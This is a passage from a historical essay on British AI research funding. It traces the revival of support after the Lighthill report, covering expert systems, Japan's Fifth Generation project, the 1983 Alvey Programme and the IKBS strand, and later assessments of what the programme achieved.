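Michie believed that the most gifted researchers were the most likely to emigrate, because foreign employers wanted them most. Elcock moved from Aberdeen to a Canadian university, where he continued to work on logic programming.

But Hayes, Doran and Longuet-Higgins all left Edinburgh for other British universities, so a group could lose people without the country losing them.

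Counting departures would miss people who wanted to enter AI in the 1970s but couldn't find a post. With grants scarce and universities short of money, these newcomers may have suffered more than established researchers.

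## The Alvey Programme and the return of funding in 1983

The robotics funding of 1980 had gone to factory machines. Broader support for AI returned after American companies began to use expert systems routinely and the Japanese government announced a large computer programme centred on machines that could reason.

### Expert systems and cheaper computers

The best-known commercial expert system, XCON, belonged to the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), the American maker of the computer that Michie had asked the SRC to buy. DEC's customers chose their own combinations of processors, memory, disks and cables, and someone had to check that the parts of each order would work together. XCON did this with rules gathered from the company's specialists. A rule might add a missing cable whenever an order contained two particular components. The programmers grouped the rules, so XCON had to consider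 only a few at a time.

According to Lam, by 1990 XCON and a companion program used between 20,000 and 30,000 rules and handled more than 30,000 hardware and software components. This was after almost ten years of development, so anyone in London who heard about XCON in 1981 was hearing about a much smaller system, though a large company already relied on it.

Computing had also become much cheaper. A search too expensive to run in 1972 might be practical ten years later. Manufacturers had also started to sell machines designed for LISP, the main American AI language. Cheap hardware could not overcome the combinatorial explosion on its own, but it was often enough when combined with good rules about a narrow subject.

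Howe believes that successful applications, especially expert systems, had dispelled the effect of Lighthill's report by 1983. Lam thought Japan was the main reason for AI's comeback in Britain. Howe better explains why officials were willing to listen to AI researchers again, and Lam better explains why they suddenly considered spending hundreds of millions of pounds.

### The Fifth Generation project

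Engineers divided the history of computer hardware into four generations: valves, transistors, integrated circuits, and very large-scale integration (VLSI), which puts a great many circuits on one chip. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry wanted to build a fifth. Its computers would use many processors at once to store knowledge and draw conclusions from it, and people would eventually be able to use them in ordinary language. The ministry made its plans known in 1980 and 1981 and presented them to foreign visitors at a Tokyo conference in October 1981. Work began in 1982 at a new institute, ICOT, to which Japanese companies lent researchers. The work lasted about ten years and cost the government more than ¥50 billion.

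The project's designers based their reasoning machine on Prolog, a language in which a program consists of facts and rules. A programmer might enter the facts that Anne is Bill's parent and Bill is Clare's, and a rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. To find Clare's grandparent, the system looks for a parent of Clare, finds Bill, then looks for a parent of Bill and returns "Anne". If a choice fails, the system goes back and tries another. Different processors could in principle explore different choices at the same time, which suited the Japanese plan. But Lam pointed out that a combinatorial explosion could still defeat Prolog when a program contained many statements.

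Prolog originated in Marseille in the early 1970s, with ideas from Meltzer's group at Edinburgh. David Warren developed a much faster version for the DEC-10 in the department that Edinburgh formed in 1974. Howe says that this Edinburgh Prolog strongly influenced the Japanese project. Edinburgh's work during the supposed AI winter therefore helped shape the programme that frightened the British government into funding AI. By then, the Aberdeen group, which had explored a similar approach in the 1960s, had been closed for a decade.

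A British delegation returned worried from the Tokyo conference. Companies feared that Japan would do in computing what it had done in cars and consumer electronics, and the industry asked the government to set up a committee to consider a joint research programme. Ministers did so in 1982, under John Alvey of British Telecom. These fears were based on limited information. As late as April 1983, a minister told the House of Lords that he had no reliable figures for Japanese spending beyond those in Alvey's report, according to Hansard (1983).

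British officials may also have misread the Japanese project. In *The Alvey Programme* (1990), Nicholas Ostler, who had worked at Fujitsu's research laboratories in Tokyo, reviewed a memoir by the programme's director, Brian Oakley, and the journalist Kenneth Owen. He criticised Oakley for believing that knowledge-based systems led the Japanese project. Ostler thought that computer design and logic programming led it, and that knowledge-based systems were only one possible use.

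### From a subcommittee to the Cabinet

In May 1982, before the Alvey committee reported, the SERC's Computer and Communications Subcommittee proposed long-term research on intelligent knowledge-based systems (IKBS), the new official name for applied AI. Sparck Jones (1984), in *Proposals for R&D in Intelligent Knowledge Based Systems (IKBS)*, describes the Alvey committee's proposals of that September as similar but on a larger scale. Researchers also held a review meeting on IKBS in September, and the SERC accepted its findings, which, according to the *Lighthill 1973 Report* overview, became the IKBS part of the Alvey Programme. So AI researchers and the SERC already had a plan when the larger sum became available.

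Alvey's committee chose four areas: software engineering, VLSI, IKBS and the "man-machine interface", or how people and computers communicate. It did not start from the markets in which Britain might compete. Alvey recalled arguing for about an hour at the first meeting that it should consider them, and then giving up.

The government took seven months to respond. In February 1983 Kenneth Baker, the minister for information technology, told the Commons that ministers had consulted widely because an investment on this scale would determine much of the industry's research (Hansard, 1983). The Industry Secretary, Patrick Jenkin, put a paper on the report to the Cabinet's E Committee (Margaret Thatcher Foundation, *Advanced Information Technology*, 1983). On 28 April Jenkin announced that the government would go ahead.

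The Alvey Programme was an unusual policy for Margaret Thatcher's government. In *Policy-making in information technology*, Keliher (1987) examined why ministers who wanted the state to withdraw from the market put public money into one of its fastest-growing sectors. In the Lords, the government argued that no company could respond to the Japanese on its own. Labour's spokesman, Lord Bruce of Donington, welcomed what he called the government's "conversion" to public funding.

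### Who paid, and for what

Alvey's committee estimated that the research would cost about £350 million over five years, with £300 million spent in industry and £50 million in academic institutions. It allotted about £26 million, a little over 7 per cent, to IKBS. AI research stood to gain more than this, because the man-machine interface programme covered speech and image processing, which many researchers counted as AI.

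The committee wanted the state to pay for all the academic work, half the cost of most industrial projects and 90 per cent of the cost of others. Peers put the state's total cost at £234 million, which implies that about £85 million of industrial research would have qualified for the 90 per cent rate. Jenkin rejected that rate because he thought a company risking only a tenth of the cost might lose interest in using the results. He set a flat rate of 50 per cent for industry, which reduced the state's share to about £200 million, with £50 million for academic work and £150 million for companies.

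Lord Avebury, for the Liberals, called this "cheese-paring" and doubted that companies would pay half when they had to share what they learned. For anyone hoping that science as a whole would gain, the source of the government's money mattered more. The government said the £200 million would come from the existing budgets of the departments of Industry, Defence, and Education and Science, so Alvey brought new money to AI without adding to those budgets.

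In a typical project, one or more companies worked with a university on research still some way from a product. If the university's part cost £300,000 and the companies' part £700,000, the state would pay all of the university's costs and half of the companies'. Each partner had to share its results and know-how with the others and license its results on reasonable terms to the rest of the programme. It also had to license them to outsiders where that was necessary to bring the results into use.

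Oakley, who moved from the SERC to direct the programme, ran it from a small office in the Department of Industry with staff on loan from companies. He was so keen on cooperation that he did not insist on any one partner leading a project. He later concluded that weak management had tended to produce weak cooperation. Some projects were entirely academic but had an industrial "uncle", a company contact meant to look out for practical uses. Oakley regretted not taking this arrangement more seriously.

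### Lighthill's advice and the new programme

Roger Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer reviewed AI in 1982 and called Lighthill's report "right for its day". Needham had broadly agreed with Lighthill in 1973, so he was not a neutral judge. The phrase was convenient for the SERC because it could now support AI without admitting that it had been wrong in 1973.

Lighthill approved of the change of policy. In his November 1982 letter to John Kingman, he praised Alvey's proposals for their links to industry. This was consistent with his earlier views. Lam observed that IKBS "maps well on to Lighthill's Category A", because these systems depend on the kind of specialised human knowledge that Lighthill had thought essential.

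Michie also saw Lighthill's influence on the programme, and deplored it. His *Comments on Martin Lam's article* (1990) argued that officials and their advisers had avoided the words "artificial intelligence" so carefully that they had to invent IKBS as a substitute. He admitted that good work on planning, search and logic programming was included under the new name. Machine learning was not, because in his view it was hard to justify without defending the bridge between psychology and computing that Lighthill had condemned. The absence of machine learning is better evidence for his case than the new name, which any sensible official might have chosen to avoid an old quarrel. But machine learning was Michie's own field, so he had a personal reason to resent its absence.

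Other parts of the programme went against Lighthill's views. He had criticised speech recognition harshly, but Alvey supported six speech-processing projects and gave Edinburgh major funding over five years to demonstrate real-time recognition of continuous speech. It also funded research on machine vision, which Lighthill had discounted. Alvey's committee gave up some of the close contact with practical problems that Lighthill thought essential, because it organised research around technologies instead of their users.

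Alvey thus followed Lighthill on the purpose of AI research but was much more optimistic about which subjects could achieve it. The separation of subjects that Michie disliked also persisted to some extent. Ostler complained in 1990 that still no project combining speech and written language processing could satisfy the separate committees responsible for each.

### More posts, and too few people to fill them

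The academic staff of Edinburgh's AI department grew from 4 to 15, and robotics again became one of its main research areas, alongside knowledge-based systems, mathematical reasoning and natural language. The department used Alvey money to begin a design system for mechanical engineers, which researchers later adapted for designing small drug molecules. A master's degree in knowledge-based systems, started in 1983, produced 40 to 50 graduates a year and was for many years the largest taught postgraduate course in its faculty.

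Companies were also asking the department for more technical help than its small staff could give. In July 1983 Howe set up a separate non-profit organisation, the Artificial Intelligence Applications Institute, to provide that help. The institute covered its costs from the start, and over its first ten years it employed about twenty technical staff and had an annual turnover of just under £1 million. Its opening so soon after the April announcement suggests that demand from industry was growing before Alvey projects could have had much effect.

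Nationally, full-time AI posts rose from about a dozen to over a hundred by 1986. Lam quotes a higher estimate from the official reviewer of the IKBS programme, who thought academic AI had gained 150 or 200 professional staff. The two figures are compatible if the reviewer included researchers on temporary contracts.

Not all of this growth was due to Alvey. In December 1982, before ministers had accepted the Alvey report, the Education Secretary announced a separate information technology training programme. It provided 70 new university posts and 1,000 additional postgraduate studentships for 1983–84 (Hansard, 1983). These were for information technology as a whole, so AI departments had to compete for them.

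Even so, there were too few trained people. Alvey had recommended 780 more graduates in relevant subjects and, according to Lord Bruce, restoring about a third of the money recently cut from the universities. The April statement addressed neither recommendation. Sutherland had warned in 1973 that first-class researchers were scarce, and the shortage mattered more now that the sums were far larger. Some of the people who might have trained the new recruits had emigrated. A student who started a doctorate in 1983 would finish when the five-year programme was more than half over. The number of AI publications rose, but much of the increase consisted of reviews of existing work, as might be expected in a field with many newcomers.

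### Michie in Glasgow

Michie founded the Turing Institute with Peter Mowforth and Tim Niblett. There he could continue the work on machine learning that he thought Alvey had neglected. The institute did research and training for companies, and closed in 1994.

Michie's evidence that the neglect was costly came mostly from business. He wrote that every profitable AI company he knew of relied mainly on his preferred method, inferring rules from examples. One of them, Brainware, had used it to build a system of more than 30,000 rules for Siemens. He put the gain to some clients at millions of dollars a year. Michie was an enthusiast writing about firms he knew, and he gave no accounts from the clients to support these claims. But the claims make it hard to argue that machine learning had no practical use and therefore did not belong in a programme for industry.

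Michie also continued to defend the link with psychology. With Michael Bain and Jean Hayes-Michie, he applied the same method to balancing a pole on a moving cart, which demands very quick reactions. He thought psychologists could use the resulting rules as an X-ray of a skill, and that this might also work for pilots.

### What the programme achieved

The argument over whether British groups should have American computers resumed under Alvey. For patriotic reasons, Oakley's directorate made a bulk purchase of the Series 63, a new, untried computer from the British company GEC. Oakley later called it an expensive mistake, and IKBS researchers suffered more from it than software engineers did. Nobody seems to have estimated how much time they lost.

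In *Look Back in Alvey*, Oakley credited the programme with better cooperation between universities and companies, a pool of skilled people and new techniques in industry, but acknowledged that it had not yet led to many commercially successful products. He blamed the poor climate for investment, especially years of high interest rates. That may explain why companies did not develop what they had learned, but not why some of the research was so far from a product.

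Ostler, a former assistant director in the government office that ran the successor programme, was harsher. He found that Britain had less of a VLSI industry than before Alvey and that software engineers still had no development method that industry could adopt. He saw no evidence that collaboration had made companies take up new technology faster. He did credit the programme with a respectable body of research and with bringing together people who would not otherwise have met.

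On AI, Lam complained that the official review of IKBS mostly described the means of research, such as staff and working groups, and few finished products. His complaint is only partly fair. Ministers had defined Alvey as "pre-competitive" research (Hansard, 1988), and Lam himself noted that international trade rules required it to be scientific rather than industrial. But the government had presented the programme to Parliament as a way to secure the products on which future prosperity depended, and by that standard it fell short. Japan's Fifth Generation project had similar trouble. A conference in late 1988 confirmed that it would take far longer than planned to reach most of its goals, if it reached them all.

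The government examined Alvey much more closely than the SRC had examined the consequences of Lighthill's report. The National Audit Office's *The Alvey Programme for Advanced Information Technology* (1988) considered the programme's value for money. Evaluators also followed the programme while it was running, an approach that *Real-time evaluation and the management of mission-oriented research* (Guy and Georghiou, 1989) called "real-time evaluation". Their work led to a book-length official assessment, Guy's *Evaluation of the Alvey programme for advanced information technology* (1991), which appeared long after the government had decided what would follow Alvey.

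*U.K. Panel Seeks $1.5 Billion to Extend Alvey Computer Project*, by Stansell, reported that a committee known as IT 86 wanted $800 million for research and $700 million for applications over five years. Alvey's successor, the Information Engineering Advanced Technology Programme, had less than £60 million over three years, with tighter limits on how much the state could pay companies. Ostler described the change as a 90 per cent cut in the money for collaboration within Britain, but his totals imply a smaller fall, from about £40 million of public money a year under Alvey to less than £20 million.

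Some British researchers could turn to ESPRIT, the European Community's much larger programme for information technology. But according to Oakley, the planners of IKBS had expected ten years of steady support at home. When Ostler took responsibility for the subject in 1988, nobody in the department remembered that plan.
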